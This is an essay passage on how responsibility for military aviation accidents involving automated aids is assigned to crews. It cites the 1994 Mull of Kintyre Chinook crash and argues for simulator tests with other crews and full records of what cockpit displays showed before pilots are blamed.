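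The crash of an RAF Chinook on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland in June 1994 shows how long a judgement against pilots can last. All 29 people on board died. Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry found the dead pilots grossly negligent, although the rules at the time allowed that finding only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". The aircraft had no flight recorder, and there were known concerns about the software that controlled its engines. The finding stood until 2011, when it was withdrawn after an independent review. The evidence was too weak to exclude causes other than the pilots, though the review didn't establish that the software had failed.

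If a pilot has two seconds to approve an interceptor launch and no evidence except the aid's own display, a consent button makes the pilot look like the person who decided, even though the pilot had little chance to check the proposal. If simulator tests show that rushed pilots approve nearly every wrong proposal, the button adds little safety, but it still lets the air force name the pilot as responsible in an accident report.

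Crews shouldn't escape responsibility just because an aid was involved. A pilot who ignores a plain conflict between coordinates and description, or who selects automatic flares over a camp against orders, has made a mistake. The test should be whether a competent crew with the same displays, training and time could have found the error. Investigators can check this by putting other crews through the same events in a simulator without telling them what is wrong. If eight crews out of ten accept the false position, punishing the crew that accepted it in flight will not prevent the next case.

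To run that test, investigators need a record of what the crew's displays showed at the time, including the uncertainty around each position, not just the corrected data that became available later. They also need the library version, the mode and the evidence behind each warning. Investigators who knew only that the Tornado's transponder was silent in 2003 could easily have blamed the navigator, who had checked the transponder's switches at the proper times.
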